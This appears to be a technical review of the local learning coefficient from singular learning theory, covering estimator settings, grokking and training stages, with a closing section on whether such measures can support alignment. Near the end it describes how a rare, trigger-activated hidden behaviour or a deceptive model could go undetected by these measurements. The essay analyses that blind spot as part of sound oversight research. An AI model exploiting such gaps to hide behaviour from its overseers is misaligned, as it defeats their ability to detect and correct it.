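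The theory also explains the rounding results less well than the straight lines suggest. Urdshals and colleagues derive a rule that a model with d weights needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the loss increase within ε. The rule assumes that a rounding cell fits inside the low-loss region if its volume is small enough. That assumption fails for the loss w₁² when the model has a second weight, w₂, that has no effect. Keeping the loss below 1/1,024 takes about 5 bits for w₁, and rounding both weights on the same grid uses another 5 for w₂. The rule gives 2.5 bits per weight, or 5 in total, which only a code that ignores w₂ can achieve.

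The rule also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, but the experiment found one for the number of levels, whose logarithm is the number of bits. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, an LLC of 300 would imply less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, so constants that the rule leaves out must account for nearly all the bits a real model needs. The experiment supports a link between LLC estimates and compressibility, but it doesn't confirm the proposed reason for that link.

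### Grokking

Grokking gives a better test than steady training, because the network's solution changes while its training accuracy stays the same. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trained a network with one hidden layer to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The average LLC estimate, computed only from the training data, rose to a peak before the network generalized, then fell as accuracy on the held-out examples rose sharply. Vaintrob says he and Panickssery found a similar result, in which the estimate tracked the description length of the algorithm a network had learned for modular addition.

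The estimate rises and then falls, which the number of training steps cannot explain, so this is better evidence than the compression curves. It still doesn't establish that the LLC can forecast generalization, because an average over seeds doesn't show whether the networks whose LLC fell earliest were also the first to generalize.

In the same experiments, the final LLC estimate grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons when the modulus was fixed, although networks of every width eventually generalized. An LLC estimate can track the change from memorizing to generalizing within one architecture, but we can't use it to rank networks of different widths by how well they generalize.

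The paper's exact formulas don't settle which solution is simpler. For 1,024 hidden neurons and a modulus of 53, the formula for a typical generalizing solution gives λ = 80,896, just below half of the network's 162,816 weights. The formula for the memorizing solution gives a lower value, between about 2,783 and 27,136, but the paper's account of grokking requires a higher one. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorization formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out its weights. A trained network may also use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which the paper notes would lower λ for the generalizing solution. That λ would fall below 27,136 only if the network used at most 343 distinct neurons. The evidence that generalizing lowers the coefficient therefore comes from the measured curves.

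### What the estimate adds to flatness

Researchers have long measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvatures in all directions. Other sharpness measures perturb the weights at random, drawing on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of randomly perturbed networks. The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses samples that follow the shape of the low-loss region instead of a fixed bell curve.

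Suppose a bowl-shaped loss has 100 directions, one with a curvature of 10,000 and the rest with a curvature of 1. If we add equal noise to every weight, the steep direction causes 99% of the increase in loss. Samples from a Gibbs posterior vary much less in the steep direction than in the others, so every direction contributes equally to the increase. If we ignore the tether, each direction adds 1/2 to the LLC estimate, for a total of 50. The trace mainly reflects the curvature of the steepest directions, whereas the LLC depends on how many directions the loss constrains.

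This difference appeared in the grokking runs, where the trace and the LLC rose and fell together until the network had generalized. After that, the LLC kept falling until it plateaued, while the trace began to rise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* suggests that further training reduced the number of constrained directions and made the remaining ones steeper. Accuracy no longer changed at this stage, so the divergence between the two measures did not reflect a change in the network's predictions. During the transition, the trace tracked generalization about as well as the LLC did.

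Neither the ResNet18 runs nor the grokking runs show whether this, or its sensitivity to fourth-power directions, makes the LLC a better predictor of test error than older measures. Estimating the LLC also takes a lot of computation for large models. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor, for a single estimate on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

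### What number the estimator returns

The true λ is a limit, whereas the estimator works at a finite tolerance, which depends on nβ, and in a neighbourhood that depends on the tether strength γ. A direction in which the loss is quadratic, with curvature a, shows how these choices affect the result. The true coefficient counts it as 1/2, however small a is. With perfect sampling, the estimator counts it as

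½ · a / (a + γ/(nβ))

A direction therefore counts almost fully when its curvature is well above γ/(nβ) and hardly at all when it is well below. Published studies have used tethers of very different strengths. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), for example, used a much weaker tether in a grokking experiment than the Pythia study did.

| Study | γ | nβ | Curvature that counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
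| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 0.01 | 30 | 0.0003 |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Urdshals and colleagues | 300 | 30 | 10 |

The last column shows that the estimate depends on a cutoff the researcher chooses. It doesn't show that one study was stricter than another, because the networks differ in the size of their weights and in their losses. A cutoff of 10 may partly explain why the Pythia estimates are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues list these estimates as a problem and call them unrealistic.

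The tolerance in the Pythia study is also far from zero. By the definition of the estimator, an estimate of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled networks have an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained network. If this is the usual loss per token, as the paper defines it, the sampled networks typically give the correct next token about 1/28 of the probability that the trained network gives it. The rounding experiment allowed the loss to rise by only 0.5, so the two measurements describe the landscape at quite different scales.

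A strong tether also weakens one of the main arguments for the LLC, its invariance under changes of coordinates. At the Pythia settings, a direction with a curvature of 10 adds 0.25 to the estimate. If we measure the same weight in units twice as large, its curvature becomes 40 and its contribution rises to 0.4, although the network computes the same function and the true contribution is 1/2 in both cases. Lau and colleagues proved the invariance for λ, and it holds for the estimate only as far as the tether has little effect.

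The choice of temperature causes similar difficulties. In theory the factor nβ cancels, so any temperature should give the same answer, but Urdshals and colleagues find that estimates are sensitive to it. The one value with a theoretical justification, β = 1/log n, did not give them stable estimates for Pythia. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* also had to tune the sampler to make it numerically stable. According to Urdshals and colleagues, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* proves that temperature controls the resolution at which estimates measure the loss landscape. Urdshals and colleagues therefore keep the settings fixed for each model and compare its checkpoints, hypothesizing that the distortion is similar throughout training.

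### Estimates away from a minimum

Midway through training, a network may not be at a minimum. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates the LLC estimate on a slope with no curvature. The samples drift downhill, so their average loss is lower than the loss at the checkpoint and the estimate is negative. For a gradient of size g, it equals −(nβ)²·g²/γ. With nβ = 30, g = 0.5 and γ = 300, this is −0.75. Reducing γ to 100 changes it to −2.25. In a real network, curvature adds a positive contribution, so an LLC estimate could rise during training only because the slope is becoming gentler.

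One can also estimate λ from the variance of the samples' losses, without comparing the samples with the checkpoint. Under the idealized volume law, the variance of the excess loss is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ. Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance. Imai proposed this method in 2019 and proved that it converges to λ under the assumptions of singular learning theory.

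Researchers usually compute losses on small batches of data, which causes a problem for the variance method because the measured loss varies even if the parameters don't move. Cai's method evaluates each sampled parameter setting on several independent batches, estimates how much of the variation comes from the batches, and subtracts that amount. He proves that the corrected figure is an unbiased estimate of the variation along the sampler's path, even if the sampler has not converged.

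Cai applied this correction to five training runs of small networks on handwritten digits. At epoch 40, batch noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, whereas the corrected variance fell to a low in mid-training and then rose. This pattern appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of training run and tether width.

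In this case the correction reversed the trend, which is a reason for caution about curves from noisy variance estimates. The 77.5% figure doesn't apply to the ResNet18, Pythia and grokking experiments, because their estimates use average losses, in which random batch noise tends to cancel. Slopes are still a problem for the variance method. On the plain slope it gives +0.75 where the usual estimator gives −0.75, although there is no minimum there for a learning coefficient to describe. Cai therefore treats measurements during training as properties of the sampled path at a chosen scale, and equates them with λ only under further conditions.

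### Do exact singularities matter?

Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that even with a perfect sampler, the limit that defines λ may not be very informative about a real network.

He argues in part that exact degeneracy is fragile, because a tiny mismatch between the network and its task usually gives a flat direction a slight curvature. For instance, sigmoid neurons can approximate a polynomial very closely but not exactly. At fine enough tolerances, the direction counts as an ordinary one, as in Bushnaq and colleagues' example. Apart from exact symmetries of the architecture, he expects the true limit to look like that of a regular model, with λ close to half the parameter count. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the singular approximation grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

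Vaintrob's main example is a matrix that a network must learn as a product of two smaller ones. The singular values of a matrix measure the strength of its independent components. If ten equal 1 and the rest are zero, the singular approximation works well, because a clear gap separates the components that matter from those that don't. But in trained networks, he reports that most singular values shrink gradually, roughly as the power law i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. A learner needs on the order of 1/s² examples to distinguish a component of strength s from zero. With α = 0.5, it could therefore detect about 100 components with 100 examples and about 1,000 with 1,000 examples. The effective number of parameters keeps growing with the data instead of settling at a value that λ could describe.

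His other example is grokking on modular addition. He cites an analysis based on mean field theory, which treats the weights of each neuron as a random draw from a common distribution. The analysis made predictions for Bayesian learning that agreed with experiments. To a first approximation, each neuron contributes a fixed amount of freedom, and that amount doesn't depend on a basin around a singularity. This would also make the LLC estimate grow with width, as it did in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. That paper explains the growth by the geometry of exact solutions, so observing the growth isn't enough to choose between the two theories.

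The objection is plausible, but parts of it are still a sketch. Vaintrob says he leaves out much of the mathematics behind the matrix example, and he concedes that approximations often work long before worst-case guarantees apply. Some degeneracy in real networks is also exact. If a ReLU neuron's input is negative for every example, the neuron outputs zero, and small changes to its weights have no effect. Vaintrob believes that in practice the estimates do not level off as the theory predicts. Other researchers look for settings where they do, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* kept nβ below 100 so that its estimates would not depend on the temperature. Such a plateau would show that the exponent is stable over some range of tolerances, but not that it stays the same all the way to zero.

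If Vaintrob is right about the limit, a perfect estimate of λ would be less useful than current estimates, because it would be close to half the parameter count for most networks, whether they had memorized their data or generalized. Current estimates use a finite tolerance, which excludes curvature too slight to matter, so they can separate networks that memorized from networks that generalized.

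With perfect sampling, the finite-scale estimate is exactly the rate at which the free energy of the tethered neighbourhood rises with the logarithm of nβ. This rate is a property of the loss landscape and the chosen neighbourhood, whether or not the limit is reached. It equals λ only when the network is at a minimum, the tether has little effect and the tolerance is fine enough.

For large networks, the geometric reading describes a quantity related to λ rather than λ itself. The estimate is still approximately the number of extra bits needed to halve the tolerance near the scale of the measurement. It is invariant under changes of coordinates and connected to Watanabe's theorems only to the extent that it approaches the limit that defines λ. An estimate of 300 for one Pythia checkpoint means little by itself, but a change from 200 to 300 between two checkpoints of the same model, measured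 with the same settings, can be informative.

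## Whether the coefficient detects stages of training

Defenders of the geometric reading also claim that the LLC curve can show when training moves from one stage to the next. If they are right, researchers could use it to find changes inside a network that don't appear in the loss, without knowing in advance what to look for.

The main evidence comes from Hoogland and colleagues, who tracked the LLC while training two small transformers. One is a language model with about 3.4 million parameters, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other has about 52,000 parameters and performs a smaller version of the regression task from the section on phase transitions, with up to eight pairs (x, y) and four entries in each x. Here every sequence has freshly drawn regression weights, so the model can't memorize a fixed list of tasks.

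### Turning a curve into stages

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a stage boundary at each plateau, where the slope was near zero. The idea comes from the Bayesian theory, in which the posterior stays in one region between transitions. But the procedure uses only the curve, so it doesn't require assuming that SGD resembles Bayesian learning.

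The result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the curve is smoothed, whether the scale is logarithmic, and how close to zero a slope must be to count as zero. These choices matter less at a peak or a trough, where the slope has to pass through zero, than where the curve pauses and then continues in the same direction. For example, a slope of 0.001 per step is 0.9 on the logarithmic scale at step 900 but 17 at step 17,000. Four of the eight boundaries in the two models are such pauses.

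| Stage | Last step | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | +26.4 | learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 6,500 | +22.5 | learned common longer sequences and began to use position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −1.57 | began to form the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 17,000 | +8.62 | completed the circuit and learned from context |
| LM5 | 50,000 | +1.77 | no significant change found |
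| LR1 | 1,000 | +21.4 | learned the best prediction that ignores context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | +149 | learned to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −12.3 | became less robust to unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −44.1 | became less robust still |
| LR5 | 500,000 | +3.56 | no significant change found |

LM stands for the language model and LR for the linear regression model.

### What the models learned in each stage

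The language model first learned bigrams, pairs of neighbouring tokens. Its predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies in the training text around step 900, when they were only 0.3 nats from the closest achievable match. At about the same time, the model began to use each token's position. Removing the position information had almost no effect on the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. During LM2 the model became much better at common sequences of three and four tokens.

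An induction circuit lets a transformer continue a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. If the name "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", a model with this circuit can complete the name more easily the second time it appears. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads use the result to find what followed an earlier copy of the current token. Two previous-token heads grew stronger during stages LM3 and LM4, and two induction heads formed during LM4. The model's loss on the 500th token then fell relative to its loss on the 50th, which shows that it was using context better.

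The heads in this circuit had begun to work together near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before the induction heads formed.

The size of a change in the LLC is a poor guide to how important a development is. The estimate rose by about 7 over LM3 and LM4, when the induction circuit formed, which is 12% of the net increase over training. The two earlier stages, when the model learned mostly short-range statistics, account for 85%. Researchers give the induction circuit much more attention than those statistics, but by this measure it constrains few additional directions in parameter space.

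The regression model first predicted values close to zero, which is the best strategy if one ignores the earlier pairs. It learned to use those pairs during LR2. In LR3 and LR4 it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Many of the weights in its final normalization layer also shrank to zero.

### Could random boundaries match as well?

The stages cover all of training, so any change in a network must fall within one of them. The formation of the induction heads during LM4 is therefore weak evidence for the method. The bigram score and the use of position are better evidence because they changed direction close to a boundary between stages.

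Some of these matches could still be coincidences. Suppose someone places four boundaries at random on a logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000, and counts a match if a boundary falls within 25% of a turning point in some other measure. Each turning point has about a 26% chance of a match, so we would expect two or three matches among ten unrelated turning points.

Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes that coincide with their stages, but they do not report a test against randomly placed boundaries. Such a test would need a list of measures fixed in advance and a rule for locating their turning points. It would then count how many turning points coincide with the stage boundaries and compare that count with the counts for thousands of random sets of boundaries.

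It is also unclear what would count as a failure of the method. Stages LM5 and LR5 have no known corresponding change, and Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have found every important development. They expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce separate stages, which is reasonable for a measure of the whole network. But unless they define "large" beforehand, neither a missed change nor a stage with no known change counts against the method.

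The method may have missed several changes in the regression model. At around 23,000 steps, the model stopped getting better at using the later pairs in a sequence to refine its predictions, although it kept getting better at using the earlier ones. Its performance on unusually large inputs also went through several phases within LR2. The LLC curve has no boundary between steps 1,000 and 40,000, so the method puts all of these changes in one stage.

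### Other runs and other measures

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the experiments with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. All five language-model runs had stages LM1 to LM4, and in three of them LM5 split into two stages. All five regression runs had the same five stages, with little variation between them.

The main plateaus therefore recur across runs. But this comparison covers only the loss and LLC curves, so it does not show that the boundaries move with the changes in behaviour. If they do, a run in which induction heads form later than usual should also have a later boundary. Checking this across enough runs would test the method without anyone having to judge whether two events are close.

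A one-layer language model provides some evidence of this kind. Like the two-layer model, it learned bigrams and began to use position at step 900, and its LLC curve also has a boundary there. However, this is the curve's second boundary. The LLC estimate had already fallen between steps 400 and 900, and Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why.

The smallest changes in the table may be noise. When they repeated the regression model's LLC estimates with different random numbers in the sampler, the standard deviation averaged 4.2, larger than the change of 3.56 in LR5. But they used the same random numbers at every checkpoint to smooth the curve, so differences between checkpoints may be more precise than this suggests. They also say that the language model's estimates are noisy late in training, and they draw no conclusions from the possible divisions of LM5.

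For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. These measures of curvature rose with the LLC early in LR2, but began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising. They began to rise again at about step 120,000, near the boundary between LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that three of the four boundaries do not show up in the Hessian.

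This shows that the LLC and curvature measure different things, but not that the LLC is the better detector. The comparison uses the LLC's own boundaries as the standard, so the LLC can't miss any of them. The turn in curvature at step 20,000 is close to a change in predictions at about step 23,000, where there is no LLC boundary. That match may be a coincidence, but so may any single match with the LLC. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in this model's loss.

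A full LLC curve also takes a lot of computation. Training the two-layer language model took about 6 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and estimating its LLC across all the checkpoints took about 200 hours. For the additional runs, Hoogland and colleagues used fewer sampling chains, which reduced the estimation time to about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with 1.5 hours for training.

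### Stages in which the coefficient falls

The LLC estimate fell in stages LM3, LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues say that current theories of neural network development do not account for this. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the standard Bayesian phase transition both involve rising complexity.

As with grokking, the leading terms of the free energy formula can't explain why the simpler solution appeared so late. The model's performance on typical sequences was still improving in LR3 and LR4, so the later solution had a lower loss and a lower LLC. By those terms, the posterior would put more weight on it at every sample size. Hoogland and colleagues point out that even when the loss is equal, an ideal Bayesian learner would not be expected to occupy the less degenerate region in the first place.

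Hoogland and colleagues have a partial explanation for the falls in λ in the regression model. A normalization layer multiplies each of its inputs by a separate weight and adds a bias. If a weight and its bias both shrink to zero, the next layer receives nothing through that channel, and the parameters that multiply that channel can take any value without changing the output. Something similar happens if the output of a matrix loses a dimension. When the next matrix has 64 outputs, losing one dimension frees 64 parameters and lowers λ by 32, which is of the same order as the fall of 44.1 in LR4. The model was trained without weight decay or any other explicit penalty on large weights, so the shrinkage must have come from the training process itself.

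The exact argument requires the weights to reach zero, but some of the collapses are only partial. For example, the weakest direction in the model's input embedding explained about 3% of the variance in the next layer's input, compared with about 24% for each of the others. A small remaining effect can lower an LLC estimate made at a finite tolerance, but we can't use the formula for exact zeros to calculate by how much. Hoogland and colleagues do not know whether the collapses account for the whole fall in the estimate.

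The decline in LM3 is much smaller and has no established explanation. One suggestion is that it may involve interactions between attention heads. The estimator could also be causing part of it. By Cai's formula for a slope without curvature, a gradient of size 0.58 would lower the estimate by 1.57 at the settings used for this model. Measuring the gradient at steps 6,500 and 8,500 would show whether this explanation is plausible. The decline appears in all five runs, so sampling noise alone is an unlikely cause.

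The stages in which the LLC falls are harder to fit into the Bayesian reading than into the geometric one, which does not require complexity to rise. But because the geometric reading allows the LLC to rise or fall at any point in training, neither outcome confirms it. A reliable connection between these movements and changes in the network could support the geometric reading.

### From "drives" to "and"

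In February 2025, the paper by Hoogland and colleagues was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The version published later that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* replaces "Drives" with "and" in the title and adds the phrase "suggestive evidence" to the abstract.

The published title fits the experiments better, because they show only that changes in degeneracy roughly coincided with changes in the networks. Showing that degeneracy drives development would require changing the degeneracy and seeing whether development changes too. The February version already left the search for a causal connection to future work.

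One such experiment could use the regression model, whose normalization weights collapsed during the same stages in which it became less robust to large inputs. Researchers could train another copy while preventing these weights from reaching zero, then check whether it still loses robustness. If it does, the collapse is not necessary for the loss of robustness. If it does not, they would still need to separate the effect of degeneracy from the other effects of constraining the weights.

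### Measuring one attention head at a time

The LLC of a whole network can hide a change if one part becomes more complex while another becomes simpler. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) addresses this by estimating the coefficient for one component, such as an attention head. The sampler varies only that component's weights. The estimate can also use the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the full training distribution.

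The experiments use the same kind of two-layer language model as Hoogland and colleagues, with eight heads in each layer. The curves for the heads start out similar, then diverge in patterns distinctive to each type of head. Estimates that use particular kinds of data also show heads becoming specialized. The refined coefficient can therefore help to identify where in the network a change happens as well as when.

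The refined values need not add up to the coefficient of the whole model. Suppose the loss is (u + v)², with u and v in separate components. The whole model has λ = 1/2, because changes in u and v can cancel. With either parameter held fixed, the other also has λ = 1/2, so the refined values add up to 1. For the loss a²b², the whole model again has λ = 1/2 at the crossing point, a = b = 0, but the refined values add up to 0, because either weight can vary freely while the other stays at zero. A rise in one head's coefficient may therefore reflect a change elsewhere in the model that has made the head's weights matter more.

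### Stages defined without the coefficient

A fairer test would define the stages by behaviour and then look at the LLC. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* does this with a simulated mouse that must find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes. In the other 60%, it is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid.

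During training, the agent usually passes through three phases:

- In phase 1, it moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if this is on a shortest path.
- In phase 3, it goes directly to the cheese.

The experimenters assign a checkpoint to a phase if its probabilities of moving in each direction are close enough to the pattern for that phase. This rule does not use the LLC, and moderate changes in the threshold shift the transitions only slightly.

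Across 25 runs, the LLC estimate averaged 28.4 in phase 1 (standard deviation 5.7), 126.2 in phase 2 (47.0) and 328.7 in phase 3 (85.2). If the estimates in each phase are normally distributed, a random estimate from one phase would be higher than one from the phase before it about 98% of the time. This is the clearest evidence so far that the coefficient tracks stages, because the stages are defined without using it.

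The experimenters chose the training settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the agent went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. Finding the transitions also didn't require the LLC, because the agent's regret fell suddenly at each one.

The plateau method would not recover exactly these phases either. In every run, the estimate gradually declined during the later part of phase 3, although the agent's policy barely changed. Hoogland and colleagues' rule would count a peak in the middle of phase 3 as a boundary, so it would mark a new stage where behaviour stayed almost the same. The experimenters interpret the decline as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. If so, the LLC detects a real change that would be missed by observing only the agent's behaviour. Confirming this would require looking inside the network for the simpler representation.

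### Larger language models

The experiments on stages described so far used networks that are small compared with current language models. Other signals can also change suddenly during training in larger models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examines 19 checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. There is a jump between steps 256 and 512 in two measures of how the model's internal states change from layer to layer. One of them, the inertia coefficient, changes far more in this interval than between later checkpoints.

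These measures do not estimate the learning coefficient, so researchers can find an abrupt transition without singular learning theory. To add something, the LLC would need to reveal transitions that other signals do not, or describe known transitions better. Urdshals and colleagues' LLC estimates for Pythia begin at step 2,000, too late to show whether the LLC also changes during this jump.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared the geometry of a larger model, Pythia-1B, with a mechanism they identified separately. The model's task was to close nested brackets correctly. To find the circuit responsible, they intervened on the outputs of the model's components and measured how its predictions changed. They then measured the local geometry of all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feedforward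 layers) at each of the 154 available checkpoints.

Their method avoids a difficulty with estimates made during training, when the model may not be at a minimum of the loss. They measure how far a change in the weights moves the model's predictions from those of the unchanged checkpoint, rather than how much it raises the loss. The checkpoint is always an exact minimum of this distance. The measurement therefore describes how freely a component's weights can vary without changing the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are good.

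Near a checkpoint, this distance depends mainly on the Fisher information matrix, whose eigenvalues serve as curvatures. Ji and colleagues derive the same dependence on a curvature cutoff as in the previous section. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1. With a cutoff of 10,000, the first contributes 99 times as much as the second, so the result is nearly proportional to the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures. With a cutoff of 0.01, each contributes about 1/2, so the result is close to half the number of constrained directions.

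Changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in how much each component affected the predictions, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after controlling for other factors. The correlation held on a separate set of inputs. But most of it came from a trend shared across the whole model, so the Fisher trace is of limited use for finding which component is changing. The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component and tracked changes in causal effect across the components as a group, but it did not track the continued growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

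This result limits what one can infer from the coefficient in a larger model, because a component can become more important to a computation without a matching rise in the number of directions that constrain it. The result does not refute the smaller studies, since Ji and colleagues did not repeat the plateau method.

They also found a problem with the usual sampler at this scale. With a standard tether, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A tether strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. The plateaus and turns in an LLC curve made with the standard settings could therefore reflect networks quite different from the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues restrict their samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same, and calculate the contribution of curvature directly.

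The bracket-closing task is a hard case for any method that looks for distinct stages, because Pythia-1B learned it gradually and incompletely. At the end of training, the model predicted the correct closing bracket in only 59.5% of cases. In 77% of its errors it opened another bracket, which was often a legal continuation, so the score partly reflects the model's tendency to continue the text.

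## What a descriptive measure can do for alignment

If the LLC curve marks real changes in a network, even imperfectly, safety researchers could use it to decide where to look. Most safety tests target a problem someone already suspects. For example, someone who worries that a model will deceive its users writes a test for deception. Researchers can compute an LLC curve without suspecting a particular problem, because they compute it from the network's weights and training data. Defenders of the geometric reading argue that this would help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want, even if nobody ever connects SGD with Bayesian learning.

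### What Timaeus hopes to achieve

When Timaeus launched in 2023, it planned to create "understanding-based evals", which would use its research on how networks learn to test AI systems. *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Timaeus researchers and academic colleagues, explains why such tests might be necessary. Two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. Most current alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, work by changing the data a model learns from. Developers choose the data and observe the behaviour, but they don't understand the internal structure that connects the two.

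*You Are What You Eat* calls for progress on "learning to read" this structure and on "learning to write" it by choosing data that produce a desired structure. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland compares the second goal to materials science, where physicists can sometimes start from the properties they want and work out how to make a material that has them. *You Are What You Eat* also considers the view that such understanding is out of reach. It answers that interpretability research has already found meaningful structure in large models, but concedes that understanding them as well as safety requires may still be intractable.

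Part of this case depends on the Bayesian reading. *You Are What You Eat* applies the free energy trade-off to SGD and warns that training could settle on a simple, misaligned solution even when an aligned solution has a lower loss. Someone who accepts only the geometric reading can't cite the trade-off as a reason to expect misalignment, but can still hope to read a network's structure from its loss landscape. Hoogland bases that hope on structural Bayesianism, the hypothesis that the geometry of the landscape reflects the algorithm a network has learned. Despite its name, the hypothesis in this form is not about how training works.

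### From a plateau to an explanation

Suppose a developer trains a language model and saves 1,000 checkpoints. She might use the LLC as follows:

1. The LLC curve is flat up to checkpoint 400, rises until checkpoint 430 and then flattens again. The loss curve shows nothing unusual. She now has an interval to study.
2. She estimates the refined coefficient for each attention head. It rises sharply for three heads and barely changes for the rest, so she also has a part of the network to study.
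3. She runs checkpoints 400 and 430 on the same conversations and compares their predictions. The later one agrees more often with opinions that the user has expressed.
4. She switches off the three heads, and the extra agreement disappears.
5. She judges whether the new behaviour is harmful and whether to change the training data.

The coefficient helps only with steps 1 and 2. Steps 3 and 4 use ordinary interpretability methods, and step 5 requires a judgement about values. Step 3 also requires her, once again, to suspect what to look for. If none of her test conversations had included a user's opinion, she would have known that something had changed but not what.

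Researchers have completed part of this sequence in a real model. In the interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland discusses how the refined coefficient helped to find a new circuit in language models, the multigram circuit, whose heads help to predict common short sequences of tokens. The discovery began with a measurement and is useful, although the circuit has no obvious bearing on safety.

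Hoogland's talk gives a reason to focus on moments of change. Biologists can draw the development of a zebrafish embryo as a branching tree in which cells become more specialized at each fork. There are far fewer kinds of fork than final outcomes. If a network went through ten independent changes, each with two possible results, it could end up in 1,024 states, but researchers would have only ten changes to understand.

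This saves work only if most of the important structure forms in distinct changes that researchers can detect. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, an early statement of the research programme, lists whether it does as an open question. A commenter on the announcement of Timaeus asked people to define "phase transition". An S-shaped loss curve is easy to observe, but neither it nor a rise in the LLC is enough evidence for a claim about a mechanism inside the network.

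### What the signal leaves out

A change in the LLC doesn't reveal whether the new behaviour is dangerous. Learning arithmetic and learning to flatter users could produce the same LLC curve. The size of the change doesn't help either, as the induction circuit showed. Defenders can reply that the signal is only supposed to narrow the search, which is fair as long as it doesn't exclude the changes that matter most.

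The LLC estimate could easily miss rare behaviours. Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour that affects one token in a million, and that destroying it would raise the loss on those tokens by 10 nats. This would raise the average loss by only 0.00001. At nβ = 30, a common setting for language models, the behaviour could directly add at most 0.0003 to the LLC estimate. The smallest change that Hoogland and colleagues counted as a stage in their language model was 1.57. Researchers could make the behaviour visible by estimating the coefficient on text that triggers it, but they would first have to know the trigger. The method is therefore weakest at detecting behaviours that nobody already suspects, which is where detection would be most useful.

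Compute may be less of an obstacle for large models than small experiments suggest. *Patterning* reports that training a model with 3 million parameters took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs one sample through the network. A related set of measurements on a single checkpoint took about 40 million. But if developers increase the data in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of that size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components on a fixed set of samples grows linearly. For a model 1,000 times larger, the same measurements would take about 0.3% as much compute as training, or about 27% for 100 checkpoints.

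This calculation assumes that the sampler works equally well in larger models. Timaeus scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, according to a review of its 2024 work listed among Murfet's posts, but frontier models are much larger. Running an estimator on a large model also doesn't show that its results are reliable. Ji and colleagues, for example, had trouble with the usual sampler on Pythia-1B.

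The most basic objection is that safety depends on how a model behaves in new situations, which a description of the loss landscape doesn't show. An LLC estimate normally uses the training distribution, on which an aligned model and a deceptive one may behave identically. If the two have different coefficients, they probably work differently, but we can't tell from the coefficients which one will misbehave later. Murfet has conceded that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize well, so it can't fill this gap by itself.

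Hoogland proposes to approach the problem by asking how a model's properties would respond if the data changed slightly, rather than how the model will behave on arbitrary new data. If researchers can predict such responses and confirm them by retraining, the measurements do more than describe a finished network.

### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to a small outside influence, for example how much a material becomes magnetized in a weak magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to neural networks. Here the system is the local posterior, the distribution that the LLC estimator samples around a trained network, and the influence is a small change in the training data.

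Let φ be some property of the network, and let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the local posterior. Replace a fraction h of the original data with data from another source. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, evaluated at h = 0

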